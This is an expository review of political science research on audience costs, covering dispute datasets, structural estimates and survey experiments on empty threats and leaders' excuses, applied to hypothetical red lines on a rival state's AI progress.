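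Military weakness may also explain the high rate of resistance to personalist dictators, who often weaken their own armies to prevent coups. Weeks doubted this because a challenger's share of military capabilities did not predict whether targets resisted the other regimes. She took that as support for Fearon's view of publicly known strength. Her result differs from Partell and Palmer's, but they studied who won a dispute, while she studied whether the target resisted.

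### Disputes without threats

Schultz and Weeks both assumed that a dispute contains something like a threat. In *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility*, Downes and Sechser (2012) examined the standard datasets and found few successful democratic threats. They read the narratives of 319 disputes from 1993 to 2001, looking for threats meant to deter the other side or make it change course. By Gibler and Hutchison's count, only 30 of the disputes contained one. Much of the rest was low-level conflict in which no leader had demanded anything.

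If a navy seizes a fishing boat and the boat's government takes no military action in response, the dataset counts the dispute as unreciprocated. But that government has not given in to a threat, because nobody made one. Even when there was a threat, a target that took no military action may have ignored the demand rather than complied with it.

Downes and Sechser therefore turned to a dataset of compellent threats, which demand that the target do something, such as withdraw from a territory. Sechser had compiled it in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (2011) because earlier research on coercion had concentrated on deterrence, which aims to prevent the target from acting. In this dataset, democracies' threats were no more effective than those of other states, and democracies were no more likely to win their crises.

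This result fits the theory badly but doesn't refute it. Gibler and Hutchison point out that Fearon had in mind troop deployments as well as spoken threats, so a dataset limited to explicit demands leaves out some of the signals that should create audience costs. The selection effect is also a problem, because if leaders avoid threats that the public would punish them for breaking, the threats they do make may be ones that would bring little punishment.

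Democracies may also threaten unusually stubborn opponents. In 17 of the 30 disputes with threats in the 1993–2001 sample, a large democracy such as the United States threatened a distant non-democracy. A government that defies a much stronger country until it receives an explicit threat is probably less likely than most to back down. If many autocrats also face audience costs, as Weeks's results suggest, democracies could have no advantage even if those costs are real and large.

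### Estimating a cost from behaviour

Audience costs can influence leaders who never incur them, and researchers can try to estimate their size from leaders' behaviour. Suppose that conceding an issue costs a leader 4, and that the cost of fighting is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 20. A leader who has made a public threat backs down only if fighting would cost more than 4 plus the audience cost. If leaders in the records back down in 40 per cent of crises, that threshold must be 12, because the cost of fighting exceeds 12 in 40 per cent of cases. The audience cost is therefore 12 minus 4, or 8.

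This penalty is inferred from the records and an assumption about how costly wars are, rather than observed. If the cost of fighting could be anything up to 30, the same records would imply an audience cost of 14.

Structural estimation is a more elaborate version of this calculation. Researchers model a dispute as a game, work out how states would behave in it for different values of the costs, and choose the values that best match the observed behaviour.

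In *Detecting Audience Costs in International Disputes*, Kurizaki and Whang (2015) estimated both the audience costs that leaders incurred and those they avoided, using data from 1919 to 1939 and a game-theoretic model of a single crisis between states. They found audience costs in several kinds of regime, but democratic leaders faced larger ones. They also report that these costs can make a leader prefer fighting to conceding, especially in very democratic countries. This lock-in effect contradicts Slantchev's doubt that leaders can raise domestic costs that high in practice.

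However, the two researchers assumed that audience costs either rise or fall at a constant rate as a country's score on a standard democracy scale increases. This assumption rules out the kind of difference that Weeks found between autocracies with similar scores.

*Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* avoids this assumption by estimating a separate cost for each country. In Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco's game, two countries each choose peace, a crisis-level action such as a threat, or a war-level action such as an attack every month. The more hostile of the two choices determines whether they begin the next month at peace, in crisis or at war. A country incurs its audience cost if it de-escalates while its opponent keeps the dispute going. The game has no final month, so a country may accept that cost if it expects a long peace afterwards, but not if it expects another dispute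 soon.

The researchers fitted this game to 179 pairs of countries over 180 months, beginning in 1993. The estimates depend mainly on how often each country starts disputes and how often it backs down during a dispute. The model also accounts for other influences on these choices, such as trade, relative power and the general cost of military action. For every country, the estimates showed a penalty for backing down, although the model also allowed for a benefit.

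### More disputes started, fewer faced

Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco calculated, for each country in each pair, what would happen if its audience costs rose slightly. In 81 per cent of cases, the country would start more disputes, even though its leader would suffer more for backing down. The country would be less likely to back down in 78 per cent of cases, and its opponent would be more likely to back down in 75 per cent. Since higher audience costs help a country win disputes, they make starting one more attractive.

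Other countries have the opposite incentive. In 84 per cent of cases, higher audience costs would lead the opponent to start fewer disputes. This deterrent effect is the main reason the researchers expected higher audience costs to increase peace overall.

Lebanon and Israel are an exception. If Lebanon's audience costs rose by one unit on the model's scale, the long-run probability of peace between them would fall by about 10 percentage points. Both countries would start fewer disputes, but their disputes would last longer because Lebanon would be slower to back down.

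Kurizaki and Whang and several earlier researchers found that higher audience costs make leaders more cautious about starting disputes, but Schultz predicted in 1999 that higher costs would lead to more crises. The disagreement may come from differences in the periods studied and the game models used, so neither answer is secure. If Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco are right, a leader who faces a strict audience might be more willing to declare a red line, since other governments would be more likely to take it seriously.

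### When the opponent is a rival

On average, estimated audience costs were larger in democracies than in autocracies, but the relationship was loose. Bangladesh, which had a fairly high democracy score, had one of the smallest costs, while Belarus and Turkmenistan had large ones. A country's audience costs were more closely related to its number of international rivals than to its democracy score, and countries with more rivals tended to have lower costs.

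Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco also grouped countries by their institutions and rivalries. The most closed autocracies, which had no legal procedure for removing the leader, had an average audience cost of about 8 on the model's scale. Autocracies with such a procedure, including China, averaged 12. More open countries with a directly elected leader and no rival averaged 17. Open countries with a rival averaged about 14, closer to China's group than to the group without rivals.

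The researchers suggest that voters give leaders more freedom in disputes with a dangerous rival. South Korea fits this explanation, because its voters live under constant threat and may prefer a leader who does whatever avoids a war. A limit on another country's AI progress would most likely concern a rival too, so an American president who let China cross such a limit might face less punishment from voters than the usual view of democratic audiences implies.

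But the comparison is rough, because the group of open countries with rivals includes Russia and Iran as well as the United States and India. The model also assigns each country a single audience cost for all its disputes, so it cannot show whether Americans would punish a leader less for backing down against China than against a weaker opponent.

The model's measure of retreat is also very broad. A month with no recorded military action counts as peaceful, so a country that does nothing while its opponent continues a dispute counts as having backed down, even if it never threatened anyone. The estimates therefore include any reason a country might dislike giving way first, such as damage to its reputation abroad, and an audience cost in the strict sense is only one possible part of them.

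### What carries over to a standing limit

Standing limits are largely missing from these studies. The main datasets start recording a dispute when a state makes a threat or takes military action, so a limit that a rival respects for 20 years may leave no trace beyond the original declaration. A limit that a rival crosses is more likely to appear, as the crisis that follows. The researchers also did not test whether voters still punish a leader for breaking a promise that is several years old, or that a predecessor made.

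The compellent threats in Sechser's dataset also differ from a declaration that a rival must not pass some level of AI capability. They would be a closer match if the rival had already passed that level and faced a demand to stop or turn back. Downes and Sechser found no democratic advantage for demands of that kind. Gibler and Hutchison argue that the public would also have to care about the issue. They contrast territory, which voters care about intensely, with disputes over trade and fishing rights, which most people ignore. AI progress in a foreign laboratory resembles neither closely, so it is hard to say how voters would see it.

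The selection effect should also influence which limits governments declare. A president who expected severe punishment for failing to enforce a precise limit would have good reason to leave it vague or say nothing. Precise limits would then come mostly from leaders who intend to enforce them and from leaders who expect little trouble if they don't. A rival cannot tell from dispute statistics which kind of leader it faces.

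## Whether voters punish empty threats: survey experiments

Survey experiments avoid the selection effect because the leader who makes the empty threat is imaginary. Researchers write a vignette, a short story about a crisis, and randomly vary what the president does in it. Kreps and Roblin say these experiments are popular in political science largely because they avoid problems that distort historical records.

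### An invented invasion

Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, reported the first direct evidence of audience costs. His American respondents read about a country that had invaded its neighbour. In one version, the president said the United States would stay out, and it did. In another, the president threatened to send troops to push out the invader if the attack continued, but sent none when it did.

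Tomz also varied the invader's form of government, motive and strength, and the interests at stake, to check whether the result depended on the details of the story. Across a wide range of conditions, respondents thought less of a president who threatened and backed down than of one who stayed out. The penalty appeared throughout the population, especially among politically active citizens, who have the most influence on policy.

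In some versions, the president displayed force or used a little of it before backing down. Only the start of fighting clearly increased the penalty, and this result led Trager and Vavreck to question Fearon's model.

Tomz also asked people why they disapproved. *Backing Out or Backing In?* (Levy, McKoy and colleagues, 2015) reports that 72 per cent of respondents cited the president "saying one thing and doing another". The figure falls to 61 per cent when those who thought the president had incompetently misread the situation are excluded. Most respondents worried about the country's international reputation for resolve, while a minority thought that leaders should be honest.

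The comparison differs slightly from the strict definition of an audience cost. The president who made no threat was silent in the earlier island example, but in Tomz's story that president announces a policy of staying out and sticks to it. Levy and colleagues point out that the public might react differently to a president who says nothing. If respondents gave the president some credit for keeping a promise, the gap overstates the penalty for breaking a threat.

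### Disapproval of the threat itself

A larger problem is that a president who backs down has both made a threat and failed to carry it out, and voters might dislike either one. Suppose a voter wants nothing to do with foreign wars. On a seven-point scale, she gives 5 to a president who stays out and 3 to any president who threatens to fight, whatever happens next. Tomz's comparison would record an audience cost of 2 points, even though she doesn't mind the broken threat. Her disapproval might discourage a president from making the threat, but it wouldn't be a reason to carry it out.

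Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, separated the two complaints. The belligerence cost is the disapproval a leader incurs for threatening force at all, and the inconsistency cost is the disapproval for failing to match words with deeds. To measure them, they added a scenario in which the president threatens force and then uses it. They measured the belligerence cost as the difference in approval between this president and one who stays out, and the inconsistency cost as the difference between this president and one who backs down.

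A president who made a threat and then backed down lost 1.36 points of approval compared with one who stayed out. Of that loss, 0.56 points were a belligerence cost, for making a threat at all, and 0.80 were an inconsistency cost, for not carrying it out. Tomz's method would have counted the whole loss as punishment for an empty threat, although about two fifths of it was for making any threat. Doves, who generally oppose using force, punished the president for making a threat, while hawks, who are readier to use force, rewarded it.

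The separation is still imperfect. A president who follows through has kept their word but, unlike the other two, has also sent troops. A hawk who gives a lower rating to the president who backs down may be reacting to the broken threat, or only to the invader still being there. Snyder and Borghard saw the same difficulty in real crises with hawkish publics.

### The same test in seven democracies

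*The Generalizability of IR Experiments* repeated this test in seven countries in early 2023. It surveyed about 3,000 people online in each country and gave the leader the local title, such as chancellor in Germany. It did not name the leader's party, which Kertzer and Brutger had varied. The table shows the average changes in approval on a seven-point scale. The middle column is the belligerence cost, or a reward where the number is positive, and the last column is the inconsistency cost.

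| Country | Backing down instead of staying out | Following through instead of staying out | Backing down instead of following through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | −0.91 | −0.50 | −0.42 |
| Brazil | −0.87 | −0.07 | −0.79 |
| Israel | −0.75 | −0.55 | −0.20 |
| Japan | −0.65 | +0.08 | −0.73 |
| United States | −0.64 | +0.38 | −1.02 |
| Nigeria | −0.52 | +1.44 | −1.96 |
| India | −0.29 | +0.53 | −0.82 |
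| All seven | −0.66 | +0.19 | −0.85 |
| Kertzer and Brutger (United States) | −1.36 | −0.56 | −0.80 |

In every country, respondents preferred the leader who stayed out to the one who threatened and backed down, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance in any of them. But the average penalty was about half the size of the one Kertzer and Brutger found. It was also modest compared with the variation between respondents, whose ratings had a standard deviation of 1.9 points.

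The belligerence results varied far more. Germans and Israelis punished a leader who threatened force and then used it, whereas Indians, Nigerians and Americans rewarded such a leader. In Brazil and Japan the effect was too small to distinguish from zero, and so was the average across all seven countries.

Americans had punished belligerence in the original experiment, so their reaction had reversed. The researchers suspect that American involvement in the Russia-Ukraine war had made intervention against an invader more popular. They also suggest that Israelis, though fairly hawkish, may see little national interest in distant disputes. The American inconsistency cost changed much less, from 0.80 to 1.02, so dislike of a broken threat may be steadier than opinion about whether to threaten.

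Hawks and doves differed across the whole sample, much as Kertzer and Brutger had found. The researchers scored each person's hawkishness from 1 to 5. They estimated that a leader who followed through on a threat, compared with one who stayed out, would lose about 0.5 points among the most dovish respondents and gain about 0.9 among the most hawkish. A leader who backed down instead of following through would lose about 0.4 points among the most dovish and 1.35 among the most hawkish. These differences partly cancel out when backing down is compared with staying out, and the researchers found no strong evidence that hawkishness affected that overall penalty. A dove and a hawk can therefore punish the same retreat by similar amounts, the dove mainly because the leader made the threat and the hawk because the leader failed to carry it out.

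A leader who has already made a threat can only back down or follow through, and the last column of the table compares those two options. German respondents imposed the largest penalty for backing down compared with staying out, but a German leader who had made the threat would gain only 0.42 points by carrying it out. In Nigeria, where that penalty was smaller, the gain would be 1.96 points. A measured audience cost can therefore be a poor guide to whether public opinion would push a leader to enforce a red line.

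### When losing a war is more popular than backing down

Trager and Vavreck objected that Tomz's comparison left out war. They ran two experiments on representative samples of Americans to measure approval of a president who stayed out of a crisis, won a concession, backed down, won a war or lost one. If fighting hurts a president's approval more than backing down does, a threat remains hard to believe however much voters dislike bluffing.

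They found that approval was highest when the other country made a concession. The penalty for backing down could also become so large that a president would get higher approval by fighting a war and losing. This is the most direct experimental support for lock-in. At least for approval ratings, it also contradicts Slantchev's doubt that leaders can raise the domestic penalty for backing down far enough to make war preferable. A president deciding whether to fight would also weigh the deaths and the damage to the country, which approval ratings reflect only to the extent that voters hold them against the president.

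Respondents punished presidents less for failing to act on vague threats than on specific ones. Trager and Vavreck contrast George H. W. Bush's statement that Iraq's aggression against Kuwait "will not stand" with John F. Kennedy's televised promise to turn back any ship carrying offensive weapons to Cuba. They expected that voters would have punished Kennedy more than Bush for failing to act, because Kennedy had said exactly what he would do. By the same reasoning, a president who promised to disable any foreign data centre above a stated size would have more to lose by not acting than one who called a rival's progress unacceptable.

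This finding partly answers their criticism of Fearon's model, since it means presidents can raise the audience cost of retreat before any fighting starts. But a specific vow creates a larger cost as soon as the president makes it. That resembles the fixed cost in Özyurt's version of the model more than Fearon's cost, which grows as the confrontation continues. A president could still raise the cost gradually by making each statement stronger than the last.

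Party did not change the basic penalty for backing down, but it strongly affected how people judged war. Democratic presidents had higher approval than Republican ones after a lost war, while Republican presidents did better among independent voters after peaceful outcomes. Support from Republicans in Congress helped Democratic presidents who chose peace, but support from Democrats in Congress helped only Republican presidents who went to war.

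One explanation is that voters trust politicians more when they act against type. If a president from the less hawkish party goes to war, voters may assume the war was necessary. Trager and Vavreck conclude that a Democratic president facing critics in Congress may have an incentive to fight a losing war that achieves nothing instead of staying out of the crisis. A Republican president has strong incentives to stay out of such a war. The same red line could therefore bind one president more than another, even if voters disliked broken promises equally from both.

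### Breaking a promise to stay out

If voters dislike inconsistency itself, they should also punish a leader who promises not to fight and then fights. Levy and colleagues call this "backing in", as opposed to "backing out" of a threat. Their examples include Abraham Lincoln, who promised in 1861 not to invade the Southern states and broke that promise within months, and Woodrow Wilson, who campaigned on keeping the United States out of the First World War and then entered it.

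The researchers divided 2,226 people into six groups and used Tomz's invasion story. In four of the groups, the president either promised to stay out or threatened to intervene, and then either kept or broke that commitment. In the other two, the president broke the commitment but cited new information, and respondents punished the president less.

This design helps with the problem Kertzer and Brutger left open. If people only cared whether the country used force, sending troops would change approval by the same amount whatever the president had said. If they care about consistency, sending troops should raise approval more for a president who had threatened to intervene than for one who had promised to stay out.

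Levy and colleagues found that the president lost support both by backing out and by backing in, but lost more by backing out. They took this as strong evidence that voters value consistency. The larger loss does not necessarily mean that voters consider a broken threat worse than a broken promise, because some respondents may have wanted the United States to stop the invasion. To them, a president who backed in had at least ended up with the right policy, while one who backed out had both broken their word and failed to stop the invasion.

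If the result applies to AI, a president who promised not to attack a rival's laboratories and then did would lose support, though less than one who threatened to attack and then didn't.

### Reputation or competence

Researchers also disagree about why voters dislike broken threats. Levy and colleagues found that concern about whether others would believe future American promises explained much of the punishment in their experiment. Judgments of the president's competence and broader worries about reputation explained less, and not consistently. The evidence for these explanations is weaker than the evidence for the punishment itself, because the researchers did not randomly assign people's concerns. Someone who already disapproves of a president may agree with any criticism the survey offers.

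Nomikos and Sambanis (2019), in *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?*, questioned whether voters punish empty threats out of concern for their country's reputation. They argued that earlier vignettes had mixed up different sources of disapproval, and distinguished incompetence, belligerence and inconsistency. Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019) describes a test in which some Americans read the usual story of an empty threat about their own president and others read it about the leader of a named foreign country. If Americans punish empty threats because they want to protect their own country's reputation, they should have no reason to punish a foreign leader for making one.

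Respondents also punished foreign leaders for backing down. The penalty was smaller, almost entirely because respondents gave foreign leaders less credit for staying out. For example, Americans might rate their own president 5 for staying out and 4 for backing down, and rate a foreign leader 4.5 and 4. The measured audience cost would be 1 point for the president and 0.5 for the foreign leader, even though both got the same rating for backing down.

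This is good evidence that national reputation is not the whole explanation, but it doesn't establish that competence is. Respondents might think a leader who makes an empty threat has misjudged the situation, or they might dislike anyone who breaks their word, and they could judge a foreign leader either way as easily as an American one. Some may also have cared about the reputation of a friendly country.

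Why voters punish empty threats matters for a leader who wants to redefine a red line. Voters who worry about reputation may forgive a change that foreign governments accept as reasonable. Voters who judge competence may forgive a leader who can show that enforcing the original line would have been a mistake. But voters who object to inconsistency itself would forgive the leader only if they believed the limit had always meant something different.

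### What a real public would notice

These vignettes put the threat and the failure to carry it out a few lines apart, and nobody in the story denies that the threat was a commitment or claims that the invader has complied. Real voters may have missed the original speech, or may hear different accounts of it from the government and the opposition. The experiments therefore show how people react once they know that a leader has made an empty threat, but not how many would find out.

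Voters are much more likely to overlook a retreat than a war, and this could change what the leader prefers to do. In the island example, a president who backs down loses 6 points over the island and another 9 for breaking the threat. If only a third of the public thinks the president broke a threat, and only they impose the extra penalty, the average audience cost falls from 9 points to 3. Backing down then loses 9 points in total and fighting still loses 12, so the president backs down. The president would prefer to fight only if more than two thirds of the public recognised the threat as broken. Experiments that describe a war and a retreat equally plainly may therefore exaggerate the pressure to fight.

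The replication in seven countries also kept only people who passed attention checks. This improves measurement but leaves out the people least likely to notice a broken promise. But Tomz found larger penalties among politically active citizens, who are more likely to follow a real crisis. A government might escape punishment from most voters and still lose support among the people who campaign, donate and contact legislators.

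Opposition politicians and journalists can also present the threat and the retreat together, as the vignette does, by replaying the speech beside pictures of the troops staying at home. Repeated coverage of a dramatic retreat might anger people more than a paragraph about an unnamed country, so experiments could understate the penalty in some crises. But an opposition that also wants to avoid war may have little reason to condemn the retreat. Trager and Vavreck expect media framing and disagreement among politicians to influence how far presidents control audience costs.

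Time may also reduce the penalty. Respondents rate the president moments after reading about the retreat, whereas a real leader can sometimes choose when voters learn the outcome. Trager and Vavreck quote Henry Kissinger advising Richard Nixon in 1971 to delay the end of the Vietnam War so that any bad results would come too late to affect the 1972 election. For the same reason, a leader could postpone admitting that a rival had crossed a red line.

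It is also unclear how much lost approval affects a leader's hold on office. Trager and Vavreck treat approval as a reasonable guide to a president's electoral incentives. They also cite a finding by Giacomo Chiozza and Hein Goemans (2004) that democratic leaders who won a war or stayed out of a crisis did not last longer in office than those who lost a war. Leaders may have avoided the wars that would have removed them, so these records do not prove that voters are indifferent. But voters choose a president on many issues at once, while respondents in these experiments judge the president on one invented crisis.

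The objection is most serious for limits that a rival crosses gradually. In the invasion story, all respondents read about the same visible act and the same clear failure to respond. If a government announced a limit on AI training compute, voters would have to learn the limit, accept an estimate of what the rival had used and decide whether the difference was large enough to count. An experiment closer to that case would tell some respondents that the rival had definitely crossed the line, and others that experts disagreed or that the government now measured compute differently. If the penalty disappeared in the uncertain versions, the public could dislike broken promises as much as Tomz found and still do little to make a president enforce the limit.

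## How leaders avoid punishment: experiments on excuses and substitutes

In most of these stories, the president backs down without explanation. A real leader would give a reason, or do something milder than the threatened action and present it as a response. Some researchers have added these options to the experiments to see how much of the audience cost remains.

A president who makes an excuse admits to not carrying out the threat and argues that this was right, while a president who redefines a red line claims that the rival never crossed it. The experiments mostly test excuses, so they are only indirect evidence about redefinition.

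### New information

In *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision*, Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz (2012) tested the excuse that circumstances had changed. Respondents read about a president who either stayed out of a crisis or made a threat and then backed down. Some also read that he had received new information suggesting that involvement was not in the country's interest, and that military experts agreed.

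Levy and colleagues reported that 33 per cent of respondents approved of the president who stayed out of the crisis, and 39 per cent approved of the one who backed down after citing new information. The 6-point difference was not statistically significant, so it is safer to conclude that the excuse removed the penalty for backing down than that it raised the president's approval above the level for staying out.

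Levy and colleagues used the same wording in their own survey in 2014, with these results:

| What the president did | Approval |
|---|---|
| Promised to stay out and stayed out | 51% |
| Threatened force and backed down | 29% |
| Threatened force and backed down, citing new information | 65% |
| Threatened force and used it | 53% |

The empty threat without an excuse lowered approval by 22 points compared with staying out. With the excuse, it raised approval by 14 points over staying out, and this time the difference was statistically significant.

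Lock-in depends on how popular backing down is compared with carrying out the threat. Carrying out the threat is 24 points more popular than backing down when the leader has no excuse, but 12 points less popular when the leader has the excuse.

The 14-point reward is probably misleading, however, because respondents who read the excuse also learned that military experts opposed intervention, while those who read about a president staying out did not. If hearing the experts' advice would have raised approval of staying out from 51 to 80 per cent, the president who had made a threat first would be 15 points behind, and most of the audience cost would remain. Levy and colleagues had no group that could rule this out. But this problem does not restore the case for lock-in, because approval of using force against the experts' advice would probably have been below the 53 per cent in the table.

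The excuse also combines a claim about new intelligence with an endorsement by military experts. In a follow-up survey, Levy and colleagues gave some respondents only the intelligence, some only the endorsement and some both. All three versions reduced the penalty, and the intelligence worked slightly better than the endorsement. A president may therefore not need the military's public endorsement, although it helps.

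The president has to offer the excuse, because voters don't readily supply it themselves. Levy and colleagues asked respondents who had read no excuse whether new information had changed the president's mind. Respondents were 8 points less likely to think so when the president had backed out of a threat than when he had broken a promise to stay out of a conflict.

These results complicate the argument that voters value consistency for its own sake. A president who changes course because of new information is still being inconsistent, yet the new information more than made up for the lost approval. Respondents seem to dislike inconsistency mainly when they see no good reason for it. Levendusky and Horowitz found that judgments of the leader's competence played a large part in the decision to punish. This fits the same interpretation, because changing course in response to new facts can look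 competent.

The sample was also unusually young. Levy and colleagues recruited respondents through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, and 86 per cent were under 44, compared with 44 per cent of American adults. The results were similar within groups such as men, women and people with more or less education.

### An appeal to the national interest

An excuse might work for an unnamed president but fail for a real one whom half the country distrusts. Evers, Fisher and Schaaf tested this in *Is There a Trump Effect?* (2019), using an experiment run during the transition after the 2016 election. Respondents read about an empty threat made by Donald Trump, Barack Obama or someone identified only as "The President".

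Republicans and Democrats imposed equal audience costs on Trump. This is surprising because he had said during the campaign that he could shoot somebody on Fifth Avenue without losing voters. The researchers concluded that people punish broken threats regardless of party. Trager and Vavreck had also found that party did not change the basic penalty, but their study used an unnamed president.

Both Trump and Obama could reduce the penalty for backing down by saying that it was "in America's interest". Even Democrats accepted this from Trump, although they doubted his credibility. This excuse is weaker than the one Levendusky and Horowitz tested because it doesn't require the leader to point to any new fact, so a leader could use it in almost any crisis.

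However, Trump had not yet taken office, so respondents had no record of how he handled foreign threats as president. They might have become less forgiving after hearing the same excuse several times. The experiment also concerned a leader's reasons for backing down, which voters can accept as a matter of judgment. Voters might be less willing to believe a distrusted president's account of how advanced a rival's AI was.

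### Doing less than the threat

Leaders can also carry out part of a threat, or replace it with something milder. Lin-Greenberg (2019), in *Backing up, not backing down*, pointed out that earlier experiments tested leaders who made a threat and then did nothing. Real leaders often "back up" instead, for example by imposing sanctions after threatening military force.

Lin-Greenberg found that substituting a less hawkish policy reduced the audience cost. *The "Commitment Trap" Revisited* (Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf, 2024) summarizes his experiment and gives air strikes or economic sanctions in place of a full invasion as examples. It describes the penalty as reduced rather than eliminated, so voters seem to give leaders some credit for partly enforcing a threat.

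Unlike an excuse, a substitute has drawbacks of its own. In the island example, backing down loses the president 6 points over the island and 9 for the broken threat (the audience cost), while sending the navy loses 12. Suppose sanctions do nothing to recover the island and lose the president 2 points by raising prices at home, but halve the audience cost to 4.5. The total loss is then 12.5 points, so the president still sends the navy. If sanctions instead cut the audience cost to 3, the total is 11, and the president chooses sanctions.

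Partial enforcement can also do some good, because sanctions might slow a rival down or make its next step more expensive, whereas an excuse changes only what voters think. A government that threatened to disable a rival's data centres but tightened its export controls instead would still have penalised the rival for crossing the line.

### Leaving the threat vague

A leader can also prepare an escape by not saying exactly how the country will respond. Trager and Vavreck tested this on 10,400 Americans in 2006. In their story, a foreign government masses troops on a smaller neighbour's border and eventually invades, and the United States does not use force. Some respondents read that the president had said the United States "will not tolerate this invasion", and others read that the president had said the US military would protect the smaller country. Respondents who read the first, vaguer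 statement punished the president less.

Smetana and colleagues tested a more extreme case. The political scientist Scott Sagan had argued in 2000 that an American president who hinted at nuclear retaliation for a chemical or biological attack could feel compelled to use nuclear weapons if deterrence failed. Even without an explicit promise, the president would want to protect his reputation at home and abroad.

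The researchers showed 1,001 American adults an invented social media post by a President Smith about an impending North Korean chemical attack. In one version, he only reported the intelligence. In another, he promised an overwhelming response and said all military options were on the table. In the third, he threatened to strike back with nuclear weapons.

In the scenario, North Korea then attacked the Japanese island of Okinawa, killing 1,400 Japanese civilians and 650 American troops. The president responded with either a nuclear or a non-nuclear strike, and respondents rated how he had handled the crisis.

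When the president responded to a chemical attack with only conventional weapons, respondents rated him about the same whether he had made a vague threat or no threat. They rated him significantly lower if he had explicitly threatened a nuclear strike. They punished him for not using the weapon he had named, even though he had substituted another military response.

People apparently noticed the nuclear hint in the vague threat but did not treat it as a promise. The researchers asked a further 151 people how likely various responses were after each threat, and these respondents rated a nuclear strike only slightly more likely after the explicit one. The difference was not statistically significant, though a sample this small could miss a real difference.

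Sagan's trap also requires that using nuclear weapons be more popular than holding back. After the vague threat, respondents preferred the president who held back. Neither threat increased their support for using nuclear weapons. Sagan could still be right about presidents, who may overestimate how much the public would punish them. Allies may also judge a president who doesn't carry out a vague threat more harshly than American voters do.

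A vague threat is weaker because the rival can also see that it leaves the leader a way to back down. An excuse based on new information weakens a threat less, because when the leader makes the threat, nobody knows whether such information will appear. This advantage shrinks if the leader's own government produces the information, as it would if voters relied on official estimates of a rival's AI progress.

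### Help from the other side

Schelling expected a target to help its opponent out of a commitment that both sides regretted. *Untying Hands* tests the similar idea that one state can make it easier for another to back down. It identifies three ways to do so: counterthreats, reassurance and normative framing (appealing to shared standards of right conduct). The experiments showed that these strategies could reduce both the audience costs of backing down and the damage people thought it would do to their country's reputation.

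A counterthreat makes enforcement more dangerous, so voters may come to see backing down as prudent, even though the counterthreat might seem more likely to make retreat humiliating. Reassurance gives voters a reason to think the issue matters less than they had feared. For example, a government that had crossed a limit on AI could promise to keep the system out of its nuclear forces. The threatening government could then say it had gained something, even though the rival kept the system.

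In Fearon's model, the rival cannot change how fast audience costs rise. If the rival can reduce those costs during the crisis, a public vow commits a leader less firmly than it does in the model. But the rival would help only if it wants the leader to back down more than it wants the leader to be embarrassed.

The following table compares the ways leaders avoid punishment. Only the experiments on new information allow a reasonably direct estimate of what share of the audience cost remains, so most of the other entries give only the direction of the effect.

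| Way of escape | Experiment | Audience cost that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Citing new information | Levendusky and Horowitz; Levy and colleagues | None, compared with staying out |
| Calling the retreat in America's interest | Evers and colleagues | Reduced |
| Taking a milder action | Lin-Greenberg | Reduced |
| Making a vague threat, then doing nothing | Trager and Vavreck | Less than after a specific threat |
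| Making a vague nuclear threat, then using conventional force | Smetana and colleagues | None detected |
| Making an explicit nuclear threat, then using conventional force | Smetana and colleagues | A significant penalty |
| Accepting reassurance or another way out from the rival | *Untying Hands* | Reduced |
| Denying that the rival crossed the line | None of these experiments | Unknown |

### When critics reject the excuse

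In the survey by Levy and colleagues, the story presented the new information to respondents as fact. In a real crisis, the public would hear it from a president with an obvious interest in being believed. Opposition politicians might reply that the information was not new, or that the president should have known it before making the threat. Journalists might find officials who disputed it.

Critics could erase the excuse's advantage over carrying out the threat by convincing a third of the public to reject it, assuming those people would judge the president as harshly as people who never heard an excuse. Approval would be 65 per cent if everyone believed the excuse and 29 per cent if nobody did. If a third rejected it, approval would be 53 per cent, the same as for carrying out the threat. If more than a third rejected it, carrying out the threat would again be more popular.

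An opposition party often has the support of more than a third of voters, but partisan distrust alone does not seem to be enough to achieve this. Evers and colleagues found that Democrats accepted Trump's excuse despite doubting his credibility. An organised campaign against the excuse might have more effect. *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* (2025) disputes the view that partisans are bound to reason in a biased way, but its main finding is that hostility makes evidence less persuasive. An excuse that relies on new evidence could therefore be less persuasive during a bitter argument between the parties.

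Trager and Vavreck's results on support and criticism from Congress do not settle this, because the president in their experiment offered no excuse for critics to rebut.

There is little evidence from real journalism. Political Violence at a Glance's *Evading Invasion* says the *New York Times* noticed Obama's inconsistency over Syria's chemical weapons, but questions whether the newspaper would have been so alert had it not long favoured more pressure on Syria. If the people who expose an excuse are mostly those who wanted military action from the start, voters may dismiss their complaints as a disagreement about policy.

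### Denying that the rival crossed the line

None of these experiments involves a limit on a quantity that rises gradually, or a president who denies that a rival has crossed the line. So they do not show what would happen if a president said that a rival's AI was still below the limit, or that the government had changed how it measured progress.

Denying that the red line was crossed could work better than making an excuse. Voters who believe the denial see no broken threat, and few could check a claim about training compute in another country. But a president whose denial turns out to be false could fare worse, because he or she has misled the public as well as backed down, and the new information that can excuse a change of mind is a poor defence against an accusation of lying.

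When a red line limits a quantity that keeps rising, a leader also has to escape punishment more than once. Participants in each experiment judge a single retreat, whereas Israel moved its limit on Iran's enrichment several times as the programme advanced. Voters might accept the first explanation and become suspicious by the third. Or they might get used to the changes and stop noticing, so that each retreat would hurt the leader less than the one before.

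## Audiences in China and Russia, and what a rival perceives

Nearly all these surveys asked people to judge their own country's leader. But a public threat deters only if the rival government expects that leader to suffer for backing down, and a government can easily misjudge another country's public.

In the island example, the vow protects the island only if the neighbour knows that the president would lose 15 points by backing down and only 12 by sending the navy. A neighbour that thinks voters won't mind the broken vow expects the president to accept the 6-point loss over the island, so it seizes the island. The president then sends the navy because of the audience cost, which has caused a fight instead of preventing one. The neighbour could also overestimate the voters' anger and stay away even though the broken vow would lose the president only 2 points and the president would back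 down.

A speech can deter the neighbour without making it certain that the navy will come. If the neighbour would gain 4 by taking the island unopposed and lose 8 by meeting the navy, it should try only if it thinks the chance of meeting the navy is below one in three. A speech that raises its estimate from 25 to 40 per cent therefore protects the island, but a rise from 10 to 25 per cent makes no difference to its decision.

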